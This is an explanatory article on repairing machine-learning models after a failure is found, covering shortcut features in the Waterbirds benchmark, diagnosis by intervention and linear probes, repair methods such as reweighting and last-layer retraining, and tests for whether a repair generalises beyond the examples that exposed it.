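# Repairing a Model After a Failure Is Found: Rewriting Rules, Targeted Data and Reweighting

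## What it means to repair a model after a failure is found

Model repair means changing a trained machine-learning model, its data or its training procedure after someone finds that the model fails in a recognisable way. Much of the vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph one label from a fixed list. In the best-known example, a classifier learns to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds and scores well on ordinary test photographs. But it often labels a gull in front of a bamboo forest "landbird", because nearly every gull in its training set had water behind it.

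Errors like this form a failure mode, which is a class of inputs that can be described in words and on which a model makes mistakes for the same reason. The photographs that revealed it are the exposing examples. A repair is any change meant to remove the failure mode. Such a change can correct every exposing example and still leave the failure mode in place.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset to produce the bird failure. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another, using ocean or natural lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

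Two labels and two backgrounds give four groups, each made up of all the examples that share a label and a background. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, gives the full breakdown. A group's share is its number of examples divided by the total.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 2,255 |
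| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 642 |

Sources disagree about which count goes with which group. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) list 3,498 waterbirds on water, 184 waterbirds on land, 56 landbirds on water and 1,057 landbirds on land, which would make landbirds on water the rarest group. But Sagawa and colleagues, who made the data, state that the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 images, and the breakdown in *ExMap* agrees with them. The 95% rule holds under either reading, so it cannot settle the question. The 2022 list looks like a slip in describing the data, and there is no sign that it affected the measured accuracies.

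Unlike the training set, the validation and test sets are balanced within each label. Sagawa and colleagues did this because a test set with the training proportions would contain too few of the rare images to measure accuracy on them reliably. To undo the balancing when they report mean accuracy, they weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group.

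High mean accuracy can hide failures on small groups. A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%, and would get every image in two of the four groups wrong. Real classifiers do better, but their worst-group accuracy is still well below their mean accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues took a standard image network, ResNet-50, that had been trained on the large ImageNet photo collection, and trained it further on Waterbirds in the usual way. It reached 98.1% mean accuracy and 74.9% worst-group accuracy. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, as seems likely, getting a quarter of them wrong lowers the mean by only about 0.3 percentage points.

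That baseline varies between papers and training settings. Sagawa and colleagues got 97.3% mean and 60.0% worst-group accuracy from ordinary training, and 97.0% and 63.7% after a wider search over training settings. *ExMap* reports 98.1% and 76.8% for ordinary training. A repair that reaches 90% on the worst group has therefore gained 30 points over the first baseline, or about 13 over the last.

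In the 2019 experiments, the network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy on new images classified every training image correctly, including all 56 photographs of waterbirds on land. It had in effect memorised those photographs, and the failure mode remained.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still tests on Waterbirds. The dataset is a convenient example, but a ranking of repair methods on it may not hold on other benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared worst-group results across several benchmarks and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

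### Features, shortcuts and ordinary training

An image classifier has two parts. The larger part, the feature extractor, turns the picture into a long list of numbers called features, which respond to things like feather texture or a stretch of blue. The other part, the last layer, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

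A core feature is a property of the input that determines the correct label, as the bird does here. A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data without determining it, as the background does here. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that if the task were to classify the same pictures by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the plumage the spurious one. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as gulls being found near water, from those created by how the data was collected. If only the waterbird photographers had signed their pictures, the signature would be a shortcut of the second kind. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a case from outside the laboratory, in which networks trained to recognise pneumonia in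 chest X-rays used metal tokens specific to each hospital.

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the training set, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), where n is the number of training pairs and each pair has an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ. The loss ℓ grows as the model's scores move away from the correct label. This objective does not require the network to use the bird rather than the background. Once a network has learned the background rule, only 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images still contradict it, and a large network can memorise them.

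Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out what ordinary training does in a toy version of the problem, and the one-shortcut case takes only a few lines. Let the label be +1 or −1. The core feature agrees with the label with probability p and the shortcut agrees with it with probability ρ, independently of one another once the label is fixed. A linear model trained on unlimited data with the standard logistic loss then ends up with the score

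score = log(p / (1 − p)) · core + log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · shortcut,

where each of "core" and "shortcut" is a vote of +1 or −1. Each vote counts in proportion to the log-odds that it is right. With ρ = 0.95 the shortcut's vote has weight 2.9. If the core feature is readable 99% of the time its vote has weight 4.6 and wins every disagreement, but at 90% its weight is only 2.2, and then the model errs on every example where bird and background conflict. So the model fails on the rare groups exactly when the shortcut was the more reliable guide in training. This is a cartoon of a deep network, of course. It does show that using a shortcut requires no malfunction: the model weighs its evidence correctly for the world it was trained on. A core feature that is never wrong does not get rid of the problem either, since in the version of the toy model with perfectly clean data gradient descent, the usual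 training algorithm, still leaves weight on the shortcut.

A repair may therefore also cause new errors. In the skewed training distribution, the background does help identify the bird, especially when the bird is small or blurred, so a model that stops using it will get some photographs wrong that it got right before the repair. These new errors are called regressions.

The training data alone cannot show which of two predictive features is the shortcut. Alavi cites a 2022 result by Lin and colleagues that two different causal accounts of the world can generate the same training distribution but imply that different features will stay reliable. Someone therefore has to add outside information, such as group labels or counterfactual pairs. A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ only in the suspect feature and should receive the same label, such as the same gull pasted onto a sea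 and onto a forest.

Making such a pair is hard, particularly in text. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) includes a task in which a model must identify a person's occupation from a description, and gender is the shortcut. The editor, itself a language model, has to change pronouns, gendered nouns, honorifics and first names, including those in e-mail addresses, to flip the gender. If it misses one, the pair still contains the shortcut. If it changes too much, it may change the correct answer, and an automatic check may still accept the example with its old label (a false accept).

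Failures also differ in where they occur in the network. In a readout failure, the features represent the bird but the last layer gives them too little weight. In a representation failure, the network never learned the bird well enough for any last layer to use it. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that readout failures are common on benchmarks like Waterbirds, and if so, some repairs can take very little compute.

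### How such failures come to light

People often find a failure by trying something. In 2021 Goh and colleagues stuck a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to household objects, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified the objects as iPods. Automated attacks can also reveal a weakness. A program searches for a patch that changes the prediction when added to an image, and if the patch looks like something recognizable, a person can describe the weakness in words. A more systematic method is to make test images for the purpose. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) used one model to locate a concept such as grass in existing photographs and another to restyle it, then checked which classes the classifier got wrong more often. Their ImageNet classifier lost 25% of its accuracy on croquet balls when the grass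 changed and none on collies. Alavi has a vision-language model caption the images a model gets wrong, and uses their differences from the easy cases to propose shortcuts to test.

### The families of repair

The most direct repair rewrites a rule inside the network. Santurkar and colleagues start with an image and an edited copy, such as a car with ordinary wheels and the same car with wooden ones. They then change the weights of a single layer so that its output for the wooden wheels matches its old output for the ordinary ones. The method uses no class labels and can be applied with a single image pair.

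Repair with targeted data means collecting or generating examples, typically counterfactual pairs, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, and training the model on them. How well this works depends on which of the model's shortcuts vary independently of the label in the new data.

Reweighting keeps the old examples and changes how much each one counts. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. It needs a group label on every training example. *Just Train Twice* (2021) needs no group labels during training. It uses a first model to pick out examples likely to belong to rare groups, then gives them more weight when training a second model.

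Last-layer retraining keeps the whole feature extractor and replaces the last layer with a new one fitted on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. It is the natural response to a readout failure but can do little for a representation failure.

Researchers repair language models by changing weights to correct a single stored fact, fine-tuning on examples of a task the model gets wrong, or training against unsafe behaviour that testers have provoked. Other methods leave the model unchanged. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* describes one that edits the input when a question arrives, which may correct the answer without repairing the model.

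### A repair or a narrow patch

A repair may change how the model treats a concept or only teach it the right answers for the examples that exposed the problem. A repair that affects only those examples and close copies of them is a narrow patch.

Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that fails on cars with wooden wheels, so its owner fine-tunes it on pictures of such cars, each labelled "car". Afterwards it recognises them, but the effect on other vehicles depends on what it learned. It may have learned that a wooden wheel is a wheel, in which case it will also recognise scooters and trucks with wooden wheels, without training on pictures of either. But it may instead have learned that wooden discs near the ground mean "car", which fits the new data equally well. The repair would then have introduced a new shortcut, making the classifier more likely than before to label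 a scooter with wooden wheels as a car. In their experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on edited images from one class usually caused more errors in other classes than it corrected.

Accuracy on the scooters can distinguish these outcomes, because the two lessons predict different labels for them. Accuracy on the examples that exposed the failure cannot, and neither can accuracy on other cars with wooden wheels, where both kinds of model do well.

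How far a repair should reach depends on how the failure was described. Suppose a repaired model handles every car with wooden wheels but still fails on scooters with wooden wheels. The repair is complete if the failure was "misreads cars with wooden wheels", but not if it was "does not treat wooden wheels as wheels". The examples that exposed the failure fit both descriptions, so choosing between them requires investigating the cause.

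## Stating the failure and finding its cause

Before changing a model, its owner should state the failure as a claim that could turn out false, test that claim, and then look for the cause of the failure. Otherwise, if the model misclassifies a photo of a car with wooden wheels on a muddy lane, the repair may target the wheels when the lane caused the error.

### From examples to a hypothesis

A testable claim has the form "changing concept C makes the model err on classes Y". Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet classifier needed grass to recognize croquet balls but not collies, so "it depends on grass" would be too broad. Naming Y also implies that the same change should do little harm on every other class.

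People can often guess C by looking at a dozen failures. Alavi automates this step. For each class, a program gathers a "trouble set" of up to 200 held-out images that the model gets wrong or only narrowly right, and a second set of the 500 training images that it gets right by the widest margin. One model captions the images, CLIP scores each image for the concepts in the captions, and a language model turns the concepts that differ most between the two sets into hypotheses. On Waterbirds, one hypothesis was that difficult landbird photographs are more likely to show a waterfront. Water was behind 93% of the landbirds in the trouble set and almost none of those in the second set.

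The hypotheses vary a lot in quality. For landbirds, the list included "a tern" and "a branch" as well as "a seaside setting", although a filter should have dropped anything that describes the bird itself. The method also needs held-out images that contain the failure. Spawrious is a set of dog photographs in which the landscape is the shortcut. In a hard version of it, the held-out images came from the same landscapes as the training images. The model made at most five errors per class on them, and few of the hypotheses named a landscape.

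### Testing the hypothesis by intervention

A difference between captions is only a correlation. Waterfront photographs might also be brighter, or show smaller birds. To find out whether concept C matters, one edits C in an image, keeps everything else the same and measures how the model's output changes. Alavi changes the suspect concept in 100 easy images per class, which should lower the model's confidence, and in 100 difficult ones, which should raise it. The measure is the margin, the score of the correct label minus the score of its rival. On Waterbirds, changing the background lowered the margin by 9.9 points on average for easy landbirds and raised it by 9.1 for difficult ones.

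Counting changed labels can miss shortcuts that support the same label, though it would be simpler. Alavi trained networks on photographs of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts, including a corner patch and a colour tint. Changing any one of them rarely changed the label, because the combined effect of the others was stronger. A test that counted changed labels found no shortcuts in three of five training runs. The margin test found all eight.

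Any large edit can move the margin, whether or not the concept matters, so the test needs control edits. Alavi first used a slight change in brightness and a blur as controls, and counted a suspect edit as confirmed if it moved the margin significantly more than both. Alavi then ran the same test on 30 placebo edits, which change the image in the same way as the real edit but keep the concept, for instance by using another background of the same type or moving a watermark. Ten of the placebos were confirmed, which showed that the controls were too weak.

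The choice of images explains this. The easy images have the highest margins, so almost any substantial change lowers them, while the difficult images have the lowest margins, which tend to rise. On Waterbirds, the easy images dropped about two points even when one background was swapped for another of the same type. Blur and brightness changes are too mild to reproduce this effect.

Once Alavi added a placebo of the same operation to the controls, no placebo passed. In a larger rerun, 14 of 64 placebos passed the old controls and none passed the new ones, while all 34 real edits from the first round still passed. Alavi chose the new control after seeing the results, which would normally be a reason for caution, but the real edits beat their placebos by such wide margins that the late choice hardly affects the verdict on them.

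Weak controls can also make a successful repair look incomplete. Alavi retrained models on images in which the confirmed shortcuts no longer predicted the label, then tested the same shortcuts again. The models still appeared to rely on them in 9 of 28 re-tests with the old controls, but in none with placebos.

However, the evidence does not show how often this test would reject a plausible but wrong guess about a model in use. In the first round, it rejected none of the 89 hypotheses that Alavi could test. That is unsurprising, because the benchmarks had known shortcuts and the only available edits were the ones that change those shortcuts.

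Passing the test shows that the model uses a feature, but neither the margin nor the training data can show whether that feature is a shortcut. Alavi included an edit that replaced the bird with one of the other class and kept the old label. The edit passed because it moved the margin, as it should for any model that uses the bird to classify the image. An audit of 50 such edits found that every one had changed the correct answer.

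Clean cut-and-paste edits are possible only for some datasets. For the others, a generative model has to make the change, and it may change too much or too little. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the shortcut. A gender edit passed Alavi's test, but an auditing model judged that 11 of 33 edits had also altered the hair colour or the person. On the bird and car datasets, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true background, partly because some hypotheses were about something other than the background. A small effect may therefore mean only that the edit failed.

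### Finding the fault inside the network

If the test confirms that the background causes the model's errors, the owner needs to know whether the network learned features of the bird at all, because a readout failure is much easier to repair than a representation failure.

In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on ordinary images and on images of birds against plain grey, which removed the background shortcut.

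| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and it got most of the worst group wrong on ordinary images. Yet with the background removed, it recognised the birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data. It had learned to recognise the birds, but in the images it got wrong, the background influenced its prediction more than the bird did. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a whole picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which fits this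 account.

All the networks had a head start because they began with weights from ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird. Removing the shortcut from the training data does not by itself stop it from affecting a model. The network in the last row, trained only on grey backgrounds, reached just 75.2% on ordinary pictures, presumably because it had never had to pick a bird out of a scene.

Blanking out the shortcut is a rough test, because the blank itself may affect the model's prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a network trained to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, which may classify a black square as a 1 because it has few white pixels. They therefore used a linear probe to examine the features directly.

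To run a probe, one freezes the network's weights, passes held-out images through the network and records the features for each image. Every group must be equally common among these images, because on skewed data the probe would give weight to the shortcut for the same reason that ordinary training does. One then fits a linear classifier, typically logistic regression, to predict the label from the recorded features, and measures its worst-group accuracy on separate test images.

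The linear probe's accuracy needs a ceiling for comparison. Kirichenko and colleagues used the accuracy of a network that they trained and tested on images containing only the core feature. Probe accuracy close to that ceiling points to a readout failure, and accuracy far below it points to a representation failure. A linear probe can miss information that the features encode nonlinearly, but this hardly matters for choosing a repair, because the network's last layer is also linear and could not use that information.

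They applied the probe to a harder family of images called Dominoes. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the shortcut. The bottom half shows the core feature, which is a 7 or a 9 in the easiest version, a coat or a dress in the next, and a car or a truck in the hardest. They trained small networks from scratch on data in which the top half agreed with the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. At 100% agreement, the networks relied entirely on the top half and scored 0% on the worst group in all three versions.

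The probe showed that this 0% had two different causes. With digits or clothes in the bottom half, the probe recovered the core feature with high accuracy even at 100% agreement, so those networks had learned the feature but did not use it. With cars and trucks, it could not do so at 100% agreement. At 99% and 95% agreement, it came close to the ceiling in all three versions. Representation failure therefore appeared only where the core feature was much harder to learn than the shortcut and no training image contradicted the shortcut.

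Alavi found a similar contrast between two networks when testing a version of Alavi's method that retrains only the last layer, on images with the shortcuts edited. On a Waterbirds variant with a watermark as a second shortcut, this raised the worst-group accuracy of a pre-trained ResNet-50 from 66.5% to 95.7%, compared with 98.2% for retraining the whole network. On cat and dog photographs with four artificial shortcuts, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached only 19.0% with last-layer retraining, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. Alavi concludes that the ResNet-18 never represented the animals.

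That may be right, but the two experiments differ in more than pre-training. The second had four shortcuts instead of two, and its core feature was weaker than each of them, since the animals alone supported only about 73% accuracy. The Dominoes networks were also trained from scratch, and the probe found the core feature in most cases. Lack of pre-training is a good reason to suspect representation failure, and the way to check is to run a probe on the actual network.

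### Finding the fault in the training data

A probe shows where in the network the fault is, but not what caused it. The cause is often that some kind of example was rare or missing in the training data, which one can check by counting the images in each group.

When a model has several shortcuts, the group of images where all of them disagree with the label can be much smaller than the counts for each shortcut suggest. In Alavi's cat and dog data, each of the four shortcuts agreed with the label 95% of the time. If they vary independently, all four disagree with the label in about one image in 160,000, and the training set had 8,000 images. The group where the model did worst was effectively empty, so methods that reweight groups had nothing to reweight there. Just Train Twice reached 0.2% accuracy on the worst group and Group DRO reached 34.4%. The edited images worked better because they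 supplied the missing combinations.

However, missing data does not imply a representation failure. The Waterbirds network in the third row of the table above represented the birds well even though its training data had no examples from two of the four groups.

Data can also cause a failure by being wrong. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, trace a set of failures back to the training examples that produced them and then erase those examples from the model. They define the harm done by a subset C of the training data D through its effect on a set of failures F:

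r(C) = log p(F | D without C) − log p(F | D),

where p(F | D) is the probability that a model trained on D gives the failed examples their correct labels. If r(C) is large and positive, the model would have done better on the failures without C.

Calculating this directly would mean retraining the model for every possible subset. Tanno and colleagues use Bayes' rule to turn the problem around. They train the existing model a little further on the failures, with correct labels, and check which of the original training examples it now finds less plausible. After an approximation, each training example z gets its own score:

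r(z) = log p(z | θ) − log p(z | θ′),

where θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the weights after the extra training. An example with a positive score conflicts with the correct answers on the failures. During the extra training, a penalty called elastic weight consolidation holds the weights that mattered most for the original data near their old values. One short round of training and one pass through the data are then enough to score every example.

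The repair starts from the original weights and trains the model to assign lower probability to the labels on the harmful examples, under the same penalty. The model with weights θ′ is used only to find these examples. The repaired model never trains on the failed examples, so it cannot memorise them.

They tested the tracing on small image datasets with defects they had added deliberately. In one experiment they swapped some labels between similar classes, such as 1 and 7 among handwritten digits, or cats and dogs in the photo collection CIFAR-10. They used half of the resulting test errors to trace the causes and kept the other half to measure the repair. They found the mislabelled images sooner with their score than with two earlier tracing methods. Further training without the images identified by the score corrected more of the held-out errors than the alternatives did, with little loss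 of accuracy on images the model had classified correctly before.

In a second experiment, Tanno and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the images in four classes. Their score selected few of these images and instead selected ambiguous ones, such as badly written digits and close-ups of vehicles. Removing the ambiguous images repaired more errors than removing all the noisy ones, which barely helped. Images that look defective to a person are therefore not necessarily the ones that caused the errors. When they instead planted adversarial images, which are altered to mislead a network, removing them helped a good deal.

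The noise experiments on digits removed 1,000 of 3,000 training images, a third of the data, so it is a stretch to say that the method found the cause of the failure. The experiments also tested only planted defects. Tracing is less suited to shortcuts, because each image involved can be correct. For example, every photograph of a gull over the sea is correct, and the harm comes from having too many of them relative to photographs of gulls on land.

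### Latent and missing ability in language models

Failures of language models rarely divide into a core feature and a shortcut, but one can still ask whether the model has an ability it does not use. *The Missing Primitive* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests this in mathematics. Each of its 182 difficult problems comes with a short statement of the key idea that makes it solvable, without the calculations. GPT-5.4 drafted the statements and three mathematically trained reviewers checked them. A model then attempted each problem with and without the key idea. If it succeeded only with the idea, the ability was latent.

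Extra text might help whatever it contains, so this test needs a control, as the image edits did. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, solved 52.7% of the problems with no added text. It solved 56.0% with a step-by-step plan that GPT-5.4 had written from the problem alone, and 64.8% with GPT-5.4's guess at the key idea. It solved 78.6% with the reviewed idea, but only 41.2% with an idea it had written itself. The benefit came more from the right idea than from having a hint. The reviewed ideas may still reveal a little of the solution, since GPT-5.4 drafted them with access to it, although the team searched them for leaked answers and rewrote four.

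Xing and colleagues then asked which failures training can repair. They took three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and collected 294 failures in which the model could not state the key idea by itself. In half of them (147), the model solved the problem once it was given the idea. They trained each model on 709 problems from doctoral qualifying examinations, using three methods. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the written proofs. In self-distillation, a copy of the model that is given the solution guides the model's attempts word by word. Their own method, ABSORB, gives the copy only the key idea and limits how strongly the copy can suppress the model's choices.

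| Training method | Repaired, ability latent | Repaired, ability absent |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Self-distillation | 21.1% | 8.2% |
| ABSORB | 23.8% | 10.2% |

Training was two to three times as likely to fix latent failures as other failures. The training problems came from a different source than the test problems, so these repairs generalized beyond the training material. Training fixed an even higher share, 30% to 45%, of the failures where the model could both state the idea itself and use it when given it, but there were only about 20 such failures.

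Even so, more than three quarters of the latent failures survived every method. Some of the apparent repairs may also be luck. Any change from a wrong answer to a right one counts as a repair, and a model can get a problem at the edge of its ability wrong on one attempt and right on the next without any training. Such problems are probably more common in the latent group.

Fine-tuning also made the 9-billion-parameter model fail on problems it used to solve. The model lost more problems than it gained, so its total fell from 70 solved problems to 59. ABSORB raised the same model's total to 80. The repair rate on past failures is not very informative unless these regressions are also counted.

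### Choosing a repair

The diagnosis narrows the choice of repair, as do the owner's data and access to the model. Someone who can only send images to a model and read its scores can run the intervention test, but a probe needs the features and nearly every repair needs the weights. Rewriting a rule needs the least data, but it suits only a failure caused by the network misreading one concept, like the wooden wheel. A failure can have several of these causes at once.

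| Cause found | Sign of it | Repair it favours | What the repair needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout failure | Probe on balanced data comes close to the ceiling | Refit the last layer | Group labels on a small held-out set, or an image editor; access to the last layer's inputs and weights |
| Representation failure | Probe stays far below the ceiling | Retrain the whole network on counterfactual pairs | An image or text editor; access to all weights |
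| Rare groups, present in training | Low counts in some groups | Reweight the groups | Group labels, at least on validation data; access to all weights |
| Groups missing from training | Counts at or near zero | Collect or generate the missing combinations | New data or an image editor; access to all weights |
| One concept misread across classes | Editing that concept alone causes errors in several classes | Rewrite the rule in one layer | One example pair; access to that layer's weights |
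| Harmful training examples | Tracing gives them high scores | Erase them, or train on without them | Correctly labelled failures, the original training data; access to all weights |
| Latent ability in a language model | Model succeeds once given the key idea | Further training, with a check for regressions | Worked solutions or key ideas; access to all weights |
| Missing ability in a language model | Model fails even with the key idea | No clear candidate: three training methods repaired 7% to 10% | Access to all weights for any further training |

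## Testing whether a repair reaches beyond the examples that exposed the failure

A repair should make the model do better on the failures that prompted it and on similar future cases, while the model does about as well as before on everything else. Tanno and colleagues compare these two aims to those of a medical treatment. The model's owner starts with only the failures, and so needs test sets for both the similar cases and everything else. If those sets are too similar to the examples that exposed the failure, a narrow repair will pass.

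### Keeping the test data out of the repair

Test images are evidence of how a repaired model will perform on new images only if they played no part in the repair. The model's owner therefore has to set them aside before the repair begins, because they can influence it even if they are left out of the training data.

When a repair uses edited images, the original photographs have to be split into repair and test sets before editing, so that every version of a photograph ends up in the same set. If someone instead pastes each gull onto a sea and onto a forest, shuffles the results and then splits them, many of the same gulls will appear in both sets.

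Choosing a repair's settings can also compromise a held-out set, though less obviously. Nearly every repair has settings, such as the layer to change or the number of training steps, and people usually choose them by trying several and keeping the version that scores best on some set of images. That set no longer counts as held out, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose 20 versions of a repair all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the owner compares them on 50 images. Each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. If the scores varied independently, the best of the 20 would average about 82%, but that version would average only 70% on fresh images. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but it is always in the repair's favour.

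Santurkar and colleagues used 30% of their altered images to choose settings, including which layer to rewrite, and tested on the other 70%. The test images were new, but the settings had been tuned on images with the same altered concept. They also tested on real photographs of vehicles on snowy roads, using settings chosen in the synthetic-image experiments. This was a cleaner test of whether the method works on a new problem.

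A test set can also gradually become a validation set if the owner keeps changing the repair in response to poor scores and testing it again on the same set. The simplest protection is a final set that the owner uses only once.

### From the exposing examples outward

The tests below start with the examples that exposed the failure and move to cases increasingly unlike them. A repair can pass the early tests and fail the later ones, and the point where it starts to fail shows what the model learned.

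The first test is to run the repaired model on the examples that exposed the failure. If it still gets them wrong, the repair was too weak or addressed the wrong cause. If it gets them right, the owner knows only that the repair took effect, since a large network can memorise a few dozen images. Scores on this test can still look impressive. *Neuron Patching* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2023) repairs language models that write code by changing one or two neurons at a time. On one set of Python tasks, this method raised the share of correct tokens (the short pieces of text that such models produce) from 81.0% to 93.5%. But the paper measured this on the same examples it had just patched, starting from a fresh copy of the model for each one, so the figure shows how often the patching succeeds, not whether a patched model writes better code in general.

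The next test uses fresh examples of the same failure, from the same classes and source. The owner has to choose them by the description of the failure, without looking at the model's answers, and test the original model on them too. Fresh examples avoid a bias in the examples that exposed the failure, which were selected because the model got them wrong. Some of those will be narrow errors that any further training would fix.

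Testing the original model on fresh examples also checks whether the description of the failure is accurate. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) presented AdaVision, a tool that helps people look for failures. A user describes a kind of image in words, the tool finds matching pictures in a collection of five billion, and the user marks the ones the model gets wrong. The tool then looks for more pictures like the failures. Gao and colleagues collected new images to match the resulting descriptions, leaving out any that users had already seen, and a large ImageNet classifier, ViT-H/14, failed on 28.5% of them. On images collected from the descriptions of a program that clusters a model's errors automatically, the classifier failed only 7% to 9% of the time, less than its 11.5% failure rate on ordinary ImageNet images of the same objects. The comparison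 is rough because ImageNet counts failures a little differently. Even so, most of the automatic descriptions had evidently not captured why the model failed, so a low error rate on those images after a repair would not have shown that the repair worked.

If a repaired model passes on the examples that exposed the failure but fails on new ones, the repair is a narrow patch. A model that passes on both may still have learned something peculiar to how the images were made, such as a wood grain shared by every wooden wheel in the repair data. Santurkar and colleagues therefore built two versions of each test set, one with the same wooden texture as the repair images and one with other wooden textures. Gao and colleagues collected a second test set from a different source, Google's image search, and removed any images that duplicated the repair images or the first test set. A drop from the first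 test set to the second means that part of the gain came from the texture or the source.

A harder test runs the repaired model on the same concept in classes that were left out of the repair. This shows whether, for example, a repair made with wooden-wheeled cars also helps on scooters with wooden wheels. Santurkar and colleagues drew the repair images in each experiment from a single randomly chosen class and included the other classes in the test. If the model makes the same errors on scooters as before, the repair was confined to cars, but if it labels more scooters "car", the repair has created a shortcut from wooden wheels to "car". The test makes sense only for classes where the altered concept caused errors before the repair, and it cannot be run on a task like Waterbirds, whose two classes are both in the repair data.

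Shortcuts that a repair did not target need their own test images. The repair is unlikely to remove them, but it may have made the model rely on them more. In one of Alavi's experiments with eight artificial shortcuts, a repair that covered four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four pointed to the wrong label. Alavi could measure this because a program drew the shortcuts onto the images and could produce every test image with every combination of shortcuts, 16 for four shortcuts and 256 for eight. With natural photographs, the model's owner can usually test only a few combinations, and only for shortcuts that someone has already thought of.

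The last test looks for regressions on ordinary data. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, because the damage is likely to fall on the few images that resemble the repair data. After changing an ImageNet classifier to treat snowy roads as roads, Santurkar and colleagues picked out the 246 ImageNet test images that contained snow. Accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three images. Across all 50,000 test images, three errors would change the accuracy by only 0.006 points, too little to notice. Because only 246 images were tested, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.5% of snow scenes.

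### A worked series

Gao and colleagues ran most of these tests on their own repair. They took 30 descriptions of failures in six ImageNet classes, such as bananas and brooms, and fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 20 images per description, 600 in all. They tested it on 50 other images per description from the same collection and 50 more from Google. To look for new shortcuts, they also wrote 19 control descriptions with different labels. For example, the original model often mislabeled lemons next to a cup of tea as consommé, so they used images of consommé as a control. A model that had stopped predicting "consommé" would fail on it. For comparison, they trained another model on 600 ordinary pictures of the same six classes.

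| Test images | Original model | After training on ordinary pictures | After training on the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh images of the failures, same source | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Fresh images of the failures, from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Control descriptions with other labels | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| Five shifted datasets, the six classes only | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
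| Five shifted datasets, all classes | 77.7% | 78.0% | 78.2% |

The five shifted datasets contain the same kinds of object as ImageNet in unusual forms, such as sketches.

The gain shrank from 18.6 to 13.9 points when the images came from Google, so part of it depended on the image source, but most of it carried over. The comparison model, trained on ordinary pictures, achieved about half of the gain without any information about the failures. A few hundred extra images of six classes may have made it more likely to answer with one of those six labels, or better adapted to pictures from the web. This comparison is the most useful part of the design because without it, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from finding the failures.

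Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment had six classes and one round of testing and repair. It also did not test the same concept in new classes.

### Measures of repair

Santurkar and colleagues report the share of errors corrected:

share corrected = (errors before − errors after) / errors before.

If a model misclassifies 20 of 50 altered images before the repair and 10 after it, the share corrected is (20 − 10) / 20, or 50%. If it misclassifies 25 afterwards, the share is −25%, because the repair caused more errors than it removed. The counts include only images that the model classified correctly before the alteration. If the model already mistook a truck for a bus when it had ordinary wheels, a repair aimed at wooden wheels cannot be expected to correct that error. The share should be reported with the counts, because a fall from four errors to two also gives 50%.

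Worst-group accuracy suits failures that follow a known shortcut. Suppose the four groups of a bird dataset score 99%, 97%, 90% and 75% before a repair, and 97%, 88%, 93% and 91% after it. Worst-group accuracy rises from 75% to 88%, but the two figures come from different groups. The fourth group gained 16 points, while the second lost nine and became the new worst. Alavi recommends reporting every group for this reason.

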